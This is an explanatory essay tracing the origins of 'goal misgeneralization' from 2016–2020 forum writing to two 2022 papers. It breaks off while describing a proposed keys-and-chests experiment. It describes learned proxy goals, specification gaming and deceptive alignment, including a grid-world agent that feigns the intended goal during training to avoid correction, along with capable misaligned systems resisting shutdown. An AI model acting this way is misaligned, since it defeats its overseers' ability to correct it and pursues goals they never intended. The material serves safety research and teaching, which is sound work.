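# The 2022 goal misgeneralization papers and the forum writing on inner alignment behind them

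## What goal misgeneralization is, and who published what when

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine learning system, faced with a situation unlike those it trained on, keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal its designers never intended, even though its training feedback was correct. AI safety researchers worry that a very capable system could work against its makers in this way even if no one rewarded it for the wrong thing.

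Two papers established the term "goal misgeneralization" in 2022. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), describes agents that were trained on simple video games and headed competently for the wrong place. The team met through the AI Safety Camp, a program that brings people together for research projects. *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) at the AI laboratory DeepMind, defines the failure more broadly and collects further examples. Much of the thinking behind both papers had already appeared in online posts and in a long 2019 paper.

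### Rewards, policies and new situations

Most of the examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The designers write the rule that determines the reward. Formally, the reward is a function of the state of the world before the action, the action, and the state afterwards. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and the training algorithm adjusts the network over many attempts so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

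Training selects a policy that scored well in the situations it covered. It does not copy the designers' purpose into the network, and several quite different policies may score equally well in those situations.

A system always trains on a limited sample of situations. Distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones the system meets afterwards, and researchers call a system in such unfamiliar situations "out of distribution". Distribution shift is hard to avoid because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, in many applications nobody can collect training data that matches what the system will meet in use.

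In a hypothetical example, a household robot's owners reward it only for putting dirty cups in the dishwasher. During training, all the dirty cups are on the dining table and the clean ones are in the cupboard, so "put dirty cups in the dishwasher" and "clear the cups off the table" require the same movements and earn the same reward. When the owners later set the table for guests, the robot steers around the chairs and loads the clean glasses into the dishwasher without chipping any, but leaves a dirty mug on the windowsill. It has kept its skills but is using them to move clean glasses, something its owners never rewarded.

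Clearing the table is a proxy for the intended goal here. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the problem as a proxy goal that encourages much the same behavior as the intended goal in training but different behavior in deployment. Which of the two goals the robot learns depends partly on its inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution that its network and training method favor, and partly on chance, such as the network's random starting values.

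Shah and colleagues apply the word "goal" to behavior that an observer can view as solving some task. They do not require the system to represent the goal internally or have any "desire" to pursue it. For the robot, "clear the table" is just the best short description of what it does.

### Two other ways to fail

Suppose the owners had bought a patterned carpet instead, and the pattern confused the robot's vision so much that it bumped into a chair leg and stopped. This is also a failure under distribution shift, but the robot no longer does anything coherent. Langosco and colleagues call this a capability generalization failure and say earlier research typically focused on it. They expect it to be less dangerous, because an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad situations. The stuck robot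 only leaves some cups unwashed, while the robot with the wrong goal undoes the owners' work and would do so faster if it were more capable.

Specification gaming is a different problem. If the owners rewarded the robot for every cup that went into the dishwasher, dirty or not, it could score highly by taking one cup out and putting it back a hundred times. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, DeepMind's explanation for general readers (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), describes specification gaming as exploiting a poor choice of what to reward. Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward has no flaws. A footnote by Langosco and colleagues distinguishes the two by their scores on the reward function. A system that games its specification scores well, while one with a misgeneralized goal scores badly in the new situation.

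Alignment researchers often call these two problems failures of "outer" and "inner" alignment. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the designers want. Inner alignment, in its broad sense, means that the trained system pursues that objective. A narrower sense applies only to systems that run an internal search guided by their own objective, and the difference between the two senses caused a good deal of confusion. A system can fail in both ways. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the case in which designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes even that goal badly.

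### Forum posts, preprints, workshops and conferences

The work on this failure appeared in four kinds of publication, and they differ in who checks a text before it goes out.

The Alignment Forum is a moderated public website for research on AI alignment. It opened under that name on 29 October 2018, after a trial version in July, and replaced the older Agent Foundations Forum, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry. The team behind the discussion site LessWrong built and maintains it, and the two sites share a database and cross-post automatically, according to the forum's *Welcome and FAQ*. In MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), the organizers wrote that they wanted to let newcomers take part while keeping a space for high-level discussion among established researchers.

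The Alignment Forum mostly screens people rather than posts. An administrator's reply in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* confirms that it accepts almost no applications and sends most applicants to LessWrong instead. Members can post without a referee's approval. Criticism comes afterwards in public comments, and can come from people who know the subject very well. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), posted on the forum in June 2021, described the AI Safety Camp team's experiments ("jbkjr" is Jack Koch's username). Five people commented, including Rohin Shah, who went on to lead the DeepMind paper, and Evan Hubinger, whose earlier writing had helped to prompt the experiments.

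A preprint is a full paper that its authors put on a public server without waiting for peer review. On arXiv, the main server in the field, moderators check that a submission is suitable, but they do not referee it or send the authors comments. Authors can also replace the text later, which makes preprints tricky evidence for when a term was first used. For example, a catalog entry for the camp team's preprint, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), lists the newer title with the original date of May 2021. At that time, the team called the phenomenon an "objective robustness failure", objective robustness being the property that a system's apparent objective stays aligned with its training objective.

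The workshop *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* at ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, accepted the camp team's paper in 2021. Its schedule lists the team's work among roughly a hundred posters. Workshops are small meetings attached to a large conference, where researchers show work in progress, and review is usually quick and light. For this workshop's 2019 edition, submissions could be up to four pages, and decisions were due about two weeks after the deadline.

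A paper at the main conference goes through much more review. ICML 2022 used double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Two reviewers read each submission. If both were negative and the area chair agreed, the paper was rejected. Otherwise, one or two more reviewers read it, and the authors could respond to the criticism before the decision. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2022 Venue Overview* lists 5,630 submissions and 1,233 acceptances, or about 22 percent.

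The same piece of work can pass through all four. ICML did not treat a preprint, or a paper at a workshop without published proceedings, as prior publication. Its call for papers (ICML, 2021) fixed the author list at the submission deadline, 27 January 2022. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind joined the camp team after that date and ran one of its experiments, so he is listed as an author on the current preprint but not in the proceedings entry for Langosco and colleagues. The call also barred authors from mentioning, in the version under review, any copy they had posted under their own names.

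Academics cite conference papers most readily and forum posts least. In machine learning, they cite preprints nearly as readily as conference papers, and workshop papers rather less. Formal rules do little to encourage citing forum posts. Under ICML's *Reviewer Tutorial*, authors did not have to cite papers made public within a month of the deadline. Whether to cite older work without peer review was a matter of good judgement and the customs of the subfield, and leaving out a relevant publication was a minor issue if it would hardly change the conclusions. Authors therefore risked very little by ignoring a forum post, but both of the 2022 papers list forum posts among their references.

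### The main works in order

- 2016: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano publish online discussions of related worries, two years before the Alignment Forum opens.
- June 2019: Hubinger and four co-authors release *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), on "mesa-optimization", the case in which a trained model itself runs an optimization process with an objective of its own.
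- 2019–2020: Vladimir Mikulik, Matthew Barnett and Hubinger develop the subject in forum posts, including two proposals for experiments and Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*.
- May 2021: The AI Safety Camp team posts its preprint, with experiments on game-playing agents.
- 23 June 2021: jbkjr and Langosco present the experiments on the forum, and a companion post on terminology appears the same day.
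- 23 July 2021: The ICML workshop includes a poster by Langosco and Sharkey, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still under the old name.
- 17–23 July 2022: Langosco and colleagues publish the conference paper at ICML, now with "goal misgeneralization" in its title.
- October 2022: Shah and colleagues release the DeepMind paper as a preprint, and the laboratory's public explanation follows on 7 October.

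Langosco and colleagues used the term "goal misgeneralization" at a conference about three months before Shah and colleagues' paper came out, but they write that they took the term from Shah and colleagues. The order of publication therefore doesn't reliably show who thought of an idea first.

### Four things to credit

The question of who discovered goal misgeneralization has several parts. One is who first suspected that a system could receive correct rewards throughout its training and still learn the wrong goal. A person could suspect this without running an experiment or having a settled vocabulary for it.

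A researcher may know that trained systems go wrong in new surroundings and still treat the robot that gets stuck on the carpet and the robot that washes clean glasses as the same kind of failure. Distinguishing them requires the further claim that a system's abilities and its apparent goal can generalize independently.

The experiment is a separate contribution from the idea. It involved choosing an environment in which the intended goal and a proxy coincide during training, training an agent there, and recording what the agent did when the two differed. Credit for the experiment can also be shared, since one person may propose a test and another run it. Langosco and colleagues' claim to the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization concerns the experiment, so it could be right regardless of who had the idea.

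The name "goal misgeneralization" is the smallest intellectual contribution, but it has an outsized effect on who gets credit, because later researchers search for the term and cite the papers that use it. They can easily miss work that described the same failure in other words.

Different people contributed the idea, the distinction, the experiment and the name, and some of them published only on a forum. The question is who contributed what, and how accurately the two 2022 papers credited them.

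## Forum writing on learned objectives, 2016 to 2020

The earliest writers on this subject asked whether a search for a good program could find one that makes its own plans, and what that program would aim at. Over the next four years, other writers extended the question to trained systems in general and began to treat a system's skill and its apparent goal as things that can generalize differently.

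### Optimization daemons and the evolution analogy

An optimizer is anything that searches for options that score well on some measure. In March 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote about searches so intense that they produce a new optimizer.

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Optimization daemons* uses natural selection as its main example. Natural selection favors whatever DNA gets copied most, and over a very long time it produced brains that can plan. These brains spread because pursuing their goals at first led to reproduction. Then people began to share ideas, their abilities grew quickly, their circumstances changed, and pursuing their goals no longer reliably led to more copies of their DNA. Yudkowsky called an optimizer that arises this way a "daemon" of the process that produced it, so humans are daemons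 of natural selection.

He was worried about an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, that optimizes its own internal parts very hard. One of those parts might become a daemon, with a goal that used to go along with the amount of available memory, and take over the whole system. Humans turned out more humane than natural selection, but Yudkowsky warned against expecting the same luck from a machine. He wanted at least one of four safeguards wherever optimization takes place:

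- The optimization is reliably too weak to create a daemon.
- The thing under optimization is too limited to contain one.
- The AI understands the problem well enough to avoid creating one.
- The AI only creates subsystems that share all its goals and safety properties.

He thought that optimization in the systems of 2016 was probably too weak, though nobody could be sure.

This story already contains much of the idea of goal misgeneralization, but a daemon has to be an optimizer, and Yudkowsky didn't contrast it with a system that simply stops working in new surroundings. The analogy also can't show how likely the problem is in neural networks, because it describes a single case of a very different search process.

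The idea predates its name. The LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a similar idea to a message Wei Dai posted on the SL4 mailing list on 31 December 2003, titled "'friendly' humans?".

### Simulated civilizations and subsystem reasoning

Paul Christiano came to a similar worry from the theory of prediction. His blog post *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (November 2016) is about an idealized predictor that no real computer could run. The predictor starts from the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which gives every computer program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length. It then discards the programs that disagree with the data so far and uses the rest to predict what comes next.

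Christiano imagined people feeding this predictor the readings of a camera and using its predictions to make important economic decisions. Some very short programs simulate a whole universe with simple physics. Given enough time, intelligent beings may evolve in such a universe and work out that someone could be using its output as a prediction. They would then have a reason to make the output match the camera until people relied on it, and to distort it when that would get them something they wanted. Mark Xu later condensed the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) to the claim that many of the programs contain agents with preferences, and that those agents will try to influence the predictions and will be able to.

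The argument compares how many bits each explanation needs. An honest program has to specify where one particular camera is in the universe, which takes a lot of bits. If only one simulated civilization in a thousand tries to influence the predictions, picking it out takes about ten more bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Christiano thought it plausible that such civilizations would start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the total weight of the programs that do anything interesting, a very large share by the standards of this calculation.

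The inhabitants of a simulated universe may be unable to use this weight to steer the predictions, because they cannot tell from inside their universe which of its features the program will output. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth came to take the argument more seriously because the universal prior does not account for any real predictor being part of the universe it predicts. He thought this might make an attack possible, but he still had many reservations.

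The argument matters here even if no such civilization could succeed. The predictor's scoring rule has no flaw, since it favors only accurate predictions, but a program with a perfect record could still be serving another purpose. Vladimir Mikulik clarified Christiano's argument in a July 2018 post, listed under LessWrong's *malign prior arguments*, and co-wrote the paper on mesa-optimization a year later.

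In January 2017 Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI, connected the worry more closely to ordinary machine learning. Langosco and colleagues list her phrase "subsystem reasoning" as an early term for the problem. She used "top-level reasoning" for reasoning that a system does in a way its designers understand, and "subsystem reasoning" for reasoning that the top level produces and the designers don't understand as an algorithm. Her examples include deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate how much reward each action will lead to. The designers understand the learning rule and the random exploration, but not what the network computes, which may involve something like predicting its future score.

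Taylor used the distinction to set out the case for MIRI's theoretical research. According to this argument, the first AI systems able to change the world decisively will need to be good at choosing actions by their consequences. If AI development continues as usual, designers won't build this ability in at the top level, so it will arise in a subsystem. A planner that arises this way will have a more or less random goal, which results in catastrophe.

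Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had led to the post, was unsure that the goal would be random. He expected selection to push it toward something reasonable in many cases, though Christiano's example had made him less confident. Taylor replied that selection probably doesn't constrain the goal much, because agents with very different final goals tend to take the same intermediate steps. She still thought the goal could match the task well if, for example, an agent's reproductive success depended directly on how well it did the task. They disagreed about how much can be inferred about an agent's goal from good performance in training, a question that is also central to goal misgeneralization.

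The following month, Taylor published *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017), which mostly restates points of Christiano's but adds a small formal model. Agent A has to design a rocket to Neptune and can simulate an alien civilization, B, to ask for a design. A design works only if a hash function, a calculation that is easy to run and practically impossible to reverse, turns it into a string that starts with 100 zeros. A knows no working designs. B knows two, one honest and one that secretly serves B's values, and gives A the treacherous one. A can check that it works and accepts it, because A cares more about having a working rocket than about avoiding treachery. If A had B's information, it could pick the honest design instead. The danger in this model comes from the subsystem having information that the main system lacks.

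### Mesa-optimizers and their objectives

Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant introduced new vocabulary for the subject in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. According to LessWrong's *mesa optimization*, the paper's introduction appeared as a forum post on 31 May 2019, shortly before the full paper.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines "optimizer" more strictly than everyday usage does. A system qualifies only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search for a way to do that was carried out by its designer and not by the cap.

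Training a neural network is a search through possible settings of its weights. The authors call the training algorithm the base optimizer and its measure of success the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected total reward. The network that comes out may be a collection of habits, or it may run a search itself, for instance over possible plans. In that case it is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and the measure it uses to rank its plans is its mesa-objective. Hubinger and his co-authors summarize the relationship in two lines:

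θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

θ is the network's weights and π is a policy. In the top line, training picks the weights whose policy has the highest expected score on the base objective. In the bottom line, a network with those weights picks the policy that scores highest on its own objective. O_mesa doesn't appear in the top line, so training can influence the mesa-objective only through the behavior that objective produces.

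Why would training produce a planner at all? *Risks from Learned Optimization* contains a toy model for this. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. The environment has N different situations, and each needs a completely different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x). The optimization that each situation receives is then

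(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training has to divide its remaining effort among all N situations, but the network can devote its whole search to the one it is in. The advantage of having the network search therefore grows as the environment becomes more varied. The authors admit that the model makes many questionable simplifications.

A system's behavioral objective is what it appears to be optimizing. Formally, it is the objective that would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behavior. By this definition, any system has a behavioral objective, even a brick. A bottle cap's might be "1 for doing exactly what the bottle cap does, 0 for anything else". The bottle cap is optimal by that measure, but knowing this is useless. The authors expected systems that search to have more meaningful behavioral objectives, though they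 conceded in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent goals.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a mesa-optimizer "pseudo-aligned" if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In the paper's example, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward during training. If the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it might go to a blue door, or it might navigate just as reliably to the red objects. A footnote adds that it might also fail to generalize at all.

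The distinction between the two failures had already been published by June 2019. Hubinger and his co-authors wrote that a pseudo-aligned system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". They treated this as a problem of mesa-optimizers, although the maze example would apply equally well to an agent that follows learned habits.

### Why training may select a proxy

The simplest reason is that the training data may not distinguish between objectives, as with the household robot's cups. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls this unidentifiability. Even data that do distinguish two objectives may not help, because training only selects for behavior. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward is for lamplight. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that maximizes button presses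 and one that maximizes light will both press the button as often as they can, so training does not favor either one.

A proxy can also save computation. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to realize that doing so slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain doesn't need to work this out. Similarly, training can give a network a proxy that usually leads to reward, which leaves the network more computation for planning. Training therefore favors proxies more in complex environments, where tracing every action to its effect on the base objective takes a lot of computation and more proxies are available.

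Proxies may also be shorter to describe. Far more objectives match the base objective only in training than match it everywhere, so some of the partial matches will probably be simpler than any full match. A network may learn proxies earlier as well. To pursue a proxy, an agent has to know how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the base objective through that proxy, it also has to know how the two are connected, which is of little use until it knows how to affect the proxy. The authors therefore expected systems to become competent at pursuing proxies before they became properly aligned, if they ever did.

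These arguments are about what training would tend to do, and none is based on experiments. Several depend on how training handles simplicity and computing time, and they can support opposite conclusions. For example, penalizing long computations might make mesa-optimizers rarer, but any that appeared would be more likely to have a proxy as their objective.

The paper distinguishes several ways in which a proxy and the base objective can be connected, using cleaning robots as examples:

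- A robot that wants to sweep dusty floors as often as possible cleans the floor as a side effect. If it gets the chance, it will scatter the dust again so that it can sweep some more.
- A robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner cleans the floor as a means to that end, until it discovers the soil in a potted plant.
- A robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist may clean well because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It stops being useful when it learns better.

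In the last case, the robot's improved beliefs are enough to change what it does, even if the floor and the dirt stay the same.

Hubinger and his co-authors worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a system with a different objective behaves well during training to avoid modification. They illustrate it with an agent on a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the agent only after each of the first two. If the agent goes straight to B, training corrects its objective and it reaches B just once, whereas going to A twice lets it keep its objective and reach B in the remaining three episodes.

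Christiano's simulated civilizations follow a similar strategy. This strategy requires the agent to understand that training will change it and to care about later episodes. The agent in the red-door maze doesn't need to understand any of this. The authors did not claim that anyone had built a deceptive system, and called their work speculative. They thought that the machine learning systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

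### Credit to earlier work, and the reward-result gap

*Risks from Learned Optimization* acknowledges Yudkowsky's article in a footnote, but the authors call "optimization daemons" a potentially misleading framework that they hope to replace. They say the term grew out of discussions of humans and evolution and suggests something humanlike.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also uses the evolution analogy. Evolution is the base optimizer, human brains are mesa-optimizers, and a decision not to have children is a possible example of their objectives conflicting. Most organisms, such as plants, only follow heuristics that evolution has selected. Its authors present the comparison as an evocative analogy and "to some extent, an existence proof", and do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. This use of the analogy is more cautious than Yudkowsky's, and probably the right one.

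*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives Christiano more credit than Taylor. The paper cites his writing on Solomonoff induction, uses his account of how many AI systems might turn on their operators at once, and thanks him for the distinction between a system that adopts the base objective and one that merely knows what that objective is. It also discusses a question from his post *Open question*, whether the smallest circuit that solves a task could contain a daemon. Intuitively it could not, because a daemon that reasons about whether to predict well could be replaced by a smaller circuit that skips the reasoning and predicts well. Hubinger and his co-authors restate this as a conjecture about mesa-optimizers. Their bottle cap example comes from a 2018 forum post by Daniel Filan. The long list of people they thank includes Jan Leike, Rohin Shah and Stuart Armstrong, but not Taylor.

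*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (November 2018), a DeepMind paper led by Leike, describes a closely related problem. The paper proposes learning a model of what users want and training an agent with that model as its reward. The problem, which the paper calls the "reward-result gap", is the difference between this reward model and the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the trained agent. In the language of mesa-optimization, it is the gap between the base objective and the behavioral objective. Hubinger and his co-authors credit Leike's paper with the idea of an objective recovered in this way, and describe inner misalignment as one kind of reward-result gap.

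Leike's team therefore described the gap between training objective and apparent objective before the term "inner alignment" appeared in the 2019 paper, and their definition didn't require an internal search. But a gap between reward and results doesn't distinguish an agent that capably pursues the wrong thing from one that has stopped functioning, like the household robot stuck on the patterned carpet. David Krueger, one of Leike's co-authors, later joined the AI Safety Camp team, which connects this paper directly to the work of 2022.

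### Robustness in two dimensions

Mikulik wrote a short forum post about the missing separation, *2-D Robustness* (2019). The idea came out of his work with his coauthors on mesa-optimization, but it had not fit naturally into their paper.

Mikulik proposed dividing robustness into two axes, one for how well a system's capabilities hold up in new situations and one for how well its alignment with the training objective does. Researchers usually treat robustness as a single measure of how much performance a system keeps when its situation changes. Mikulik pointed out that this does not distinguish a system that breaks down from one that competently pursues the wrong objective.

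More robustness is always better when it is measured on a single axis, but it can be worse when competence and goals are treated as separate axes. If a system's objective is going to differ from the intended one, people may prefer the system to become thoroughly confused, because a capable system might resist attempts to shut it down. Ordinary machine learning research that makes agents more competent in unfamiliar surroundings is therefore an improvement only if their goals carry over as well.

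Mikulik conceded that using a single axis has a practical advantage, because a researcher can measure the difference between the reward in training and the reward in the new situation. He had no comparable way to measure capability and alignment separately, and offered the two-axis picture as an intuition.

Langosco and colleagues later wrote that the mesa-optimization paper and Mikulik's post were "perhaps the first" to draw the distinction explicitly. The "perhaps" is justified, because Mikulik connected his two failures to Christiano's earlier division of failures into benign and malign ones. Mikulik added the claim that these are independent dimensions of robustness, and the 2022 papers use the distinction in this form.

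### Hubinger's diagram

Mikulik still wrote about mesa-optimizers. In November 2020, Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* gave the more general property a name, objective robustness, and fitted it into a diagram with the other concepts. Each arrow in the diagram is an implication: if the problems at the start of an arrow are solved, then so is the problem at its end. From the bottom up, it reads:

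- Inner alignment implies objective robustness.
- Outer alignment and objective robustness together imply intent alignment.
- Intent alignment and capability robustness together imply alignment.

Alignment, at the top of the diagram, means that an agent doesn't take actions people would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. An agent is intent aligned if perfectly pursuing its behavioral objective would meet that standard. Such an agent may still do harm by mistake, so the diagram also includes capability robustness, which means that the agent pursues its behavioral objective well even outside its training conditions. Objective robustness is the match between the behavioral objective and the base objective.

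The household robot that loaded clean glasses into the dishwasher fails on objective robustness, and the one that got stuck on the carpet fails on capability robustness. An AI trained to make as many paperclips as possible fails on outer alignment, because its base objective was bad.

Hubinger put inner alignment at the bottom of his hierarchy of terms and reserved it for systems that run an internal search. If such a system's mesa-objective is right, its behavioral objective should be right too. The reverse does not hold, because a system that doesn't search has no mesa-objective to align and can still be objective robust. Under these definitions, "inner alignment" has only the narrower of its two meanings, and the looser one, in which capabilities generalize and the objective does not, becomes a failure of objective robustness. Because that failure did not depend on mesa-optimization, researchers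 could look for it in an ordinary trained agent without first showing that the agent was searching.

Hubinger added a second version of the diagram with robustness at its center instead of intent alignment. He intended the two versions to be equivalent, but the AI Safety Camp team discussed the choice between them in a separate post in June 2021.

Readers found several problems with the definitions. Hubinger called an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned. One commenter objected that a model could get a perfect score on any finite set of data by memorizing the answers, and nobody would call that model aligned. Hubinger responded by requiring optimal performance on every input the model ever meets, including those after training. This rules out memorizing the training set, but it also means that outer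 alignment describes a model that still performs optimally after any distribution shift it meets.

A reviewer of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* questioned the implication at the top of its diagram with the example of a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. Since the researcher's intentions are good, under the diagram the resulting catastrophe must come from a lack of capability robustness, but the reviewer could not see in what sense the researcher lacked it. The reviewer also found it far from clear what "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" means, which the definition of the behavioral objective relies on.

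Rohin Shah, who summarized the post for his Alignment Newsletter, was glad to see the terms defined but did not want to divide them so sharply. He expected performance to improve smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, with no clear divide between capability robustness and objective robustness. His 2022 paper nevertheless relies on distinguishing the two.

### Can behavior be divided into skill and goal?

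A deeper objection from the forum comments draws on a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. They showed that if an agent's behavior comes from a goal and a method of pursuing it, many pairs of goal and method produce exactly the same behavior. An agent that wants some outcome and always picks the best action for it behaves just like an agent that wants the opposite and always picks the worst. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as the sensible one. *Risks from Learned Optimization* had already noted that an agent's behavior generally doesn't uniquely determine its reward function.

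The agent that walks to a red object and ignores the blue door can be described in two ways. One observer might say that it navigates well and wants red things, while another might say that it wants doors and is bad at recognizing them. Both descriptions predict the same path through the maze, but they differ on whether the agent's objective or its capability has failed. If behavior is the only evidence, the distinction between Mikulik's two axes depends partly on how the observer chooses to describe the agent.

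Defenders of the distinction can answer that people routinely divide behavior into skill and goal by assuming that some kinds of mistake are more plausible than others. An agent that finds its way around unfamiliar walls and ends up at a red object every time has kept most of its skills. The description "it goes to red things" is short and predicts what the agent will do in the next maze, although it may also be possible to describe the failure as a recognition error. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the assumptions behind such a division can't come from the behavior alone, but that doesn't make them bad assumptions. The choice of description may not matter much for safety, because a capable agent that heads for the wrong place is dangerous under both.

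A mesa-optimizer's objective is part of its internal workings, so a researcher who could read those workings would not have to infer the objective from behavior. This was not practical in 2019. Neural networks were hard to interpret and the definition of an optimizer was imprecise, so Hubinger and his co-authors thought it would be difficult to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimizer at all. Objective robustness can be tested without examining the network's internals, if the observer makes some assumptions about what counts as a goal. The game-playing experiments that forum members had begun to propose, with mazes and keys, all rely on such assumptions.

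## Experiments proposed on the forum, and the 2021 preprint that ran them

By September 2019 the forum's writers could explain why a capable agent might learn the wrong goal, but their examples were imaginary robots and mazes. Evan Hubinger published two proposals for real experiments that month, and Matthew Barnett added another a few days later. A team from the AI Safety Camp ran versions of these experiments in 2021.

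### Hubinger's call for experiments

Hubinger wrote *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019) as part of his research at OpenAI, with guidance from Paul Christiano. He called it mostly a "brain dump" and expected all of its proposals to need a lot more work. In one proposal, an agent can see the reward it received on the previous step. Experimenters would falsify that number at test time to see whether the agent follows it or keeps doing what used to earn reward. In another, the agent can do something now that raises its reward in the next episode, which tests whether it will pursue reward beyond the current episode.

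In the proposal closest to goal misgeneralization, "Objective unidentifiability", experimenters would train an agent in an environment where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then test it where those objectives call for different actions. Hubinger especially wanted them to look for a proxy that the agent pursues competently in the new environment while earning little of the true reward. Knowing which proxies networks tend to learn would help researchers push networks toward the right objective, and a clear example would help persuade people that the problem was real.

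Hubinger thought such an agent might need "optimization-as-a-layer", a built-in component that solves an optimization problem whenever the network runs. A reader suggested SATNet, a logical constraint solver that designers can train together with the rest of a network. Another reader complained that "RL agent" was ambiguous, because some people mean an agent produced by reinforcement learning and others mean an agent that tries to maximize its reward. Hubinger, who always meant the former, replied that training an agent by reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that it tries to maximize reward. All of these experiments rest on that assumption.

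Hubinger told readers that they didn't need his permission to take on a proposal. In a footnote, he asked them to say where they got the idea and to tell him about any results.

### The maze with a green arrow

Hubinger soon wrote a second post about the experiment he most wanted someone to run. The camp team's reference list dates it to 2020, but the links below *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* date it to 23 September 2019, about twenty months before the team's preprint came out.

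In this experiment, an agent trains on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. The experimenters then put it in a larger maze and move the arrow away from the exit. The agent might fail to navigate the larger maze, find the exit as intended, or navigate skillfully to the arrow. Hubinger defined an inner alignment failure as the last outcome, in which an agent's capabilities generalize but its objective does not. A year later, he dropped this broader sense of "inner alignment" and used the term "objective robustness" instead.

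One reader praised the example and said they were unsure, on seeing the larger maze, whether the agent was supposed to look for the arrow or the exit. An agent that has only seen the two together has no better way of knowing which to look for.

Hubinger worried that a demonstration could be too trivial. If designers deliberately make two rewards identical during training, nobody should be very surprised when the agent generalizes according to the wrong one. He thought even that demonstration would be worthwhile, but he wanted an environment natural enough to show that the problem isn't confined to artificial cases, with proxies obvious enough for experimenters to test each one. He suggested a physics sandbox, with Minecraft or simple grid worlds as alternatives. Ideally, the environment would also let experimenters test his guess that networks tend to learn proxies that are easy to optimize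 and simple to describe in terms of the network's input.

Hubinger assumed that the network would have to run some kind of internal search, since otherwise it would have no objective that could fail to generalize. Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, disagreed in a comment. He had recently drafted a similar proposal, which Hubinger acknowledged in a footnote. Shah argued that a network can learn heuristics that generalize well and look nothing like search. An observer can still infer an objective from the network's behavior by taking the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as if it had goals.

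They also disagreed about what the experiment was for. Shah thought there were so many possible objectives that ordinary training would almost inevitably lead to a wrong one, so he cared less about finding out which proxies networks prefer. He mainly wanted an example that would convince machine learning researchers, and preferred a realistic setting like Minecraft for that reason. He expected the agent to keep its ability to navigate if the experimenters only moved the arrow, but thought a complete breakdown more likely than not if they also made the maze larger. The camp team later moved the reward and kept the mazes much the same, which is the case where Shah expected the agent to still navigate.

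Shah wasn't planning to work on his proposal soon and invited others to do so. His involvement in this line of research began with that proposal, about three years before the DeepMind paper.

### Barnett's keys and chests

Barnett proposed a much smaller environment. An agent moves around a grid with walls, keys and chests. It picks up any key it walks over. Reaching a chest while carrying a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward.

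During training, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce. An agent that only collects keys does very well, because it nearly always runs into a chest on the way to the next key. Barnett hoped training would produce an agent with this simpler objective. The experimenters would then reverse the proportions, so that an agent with that objective would spend its time gathering keys it had no use for. Barnett compared this to how people still crave calories, which were scarce for our ancestors but are now plentiful.

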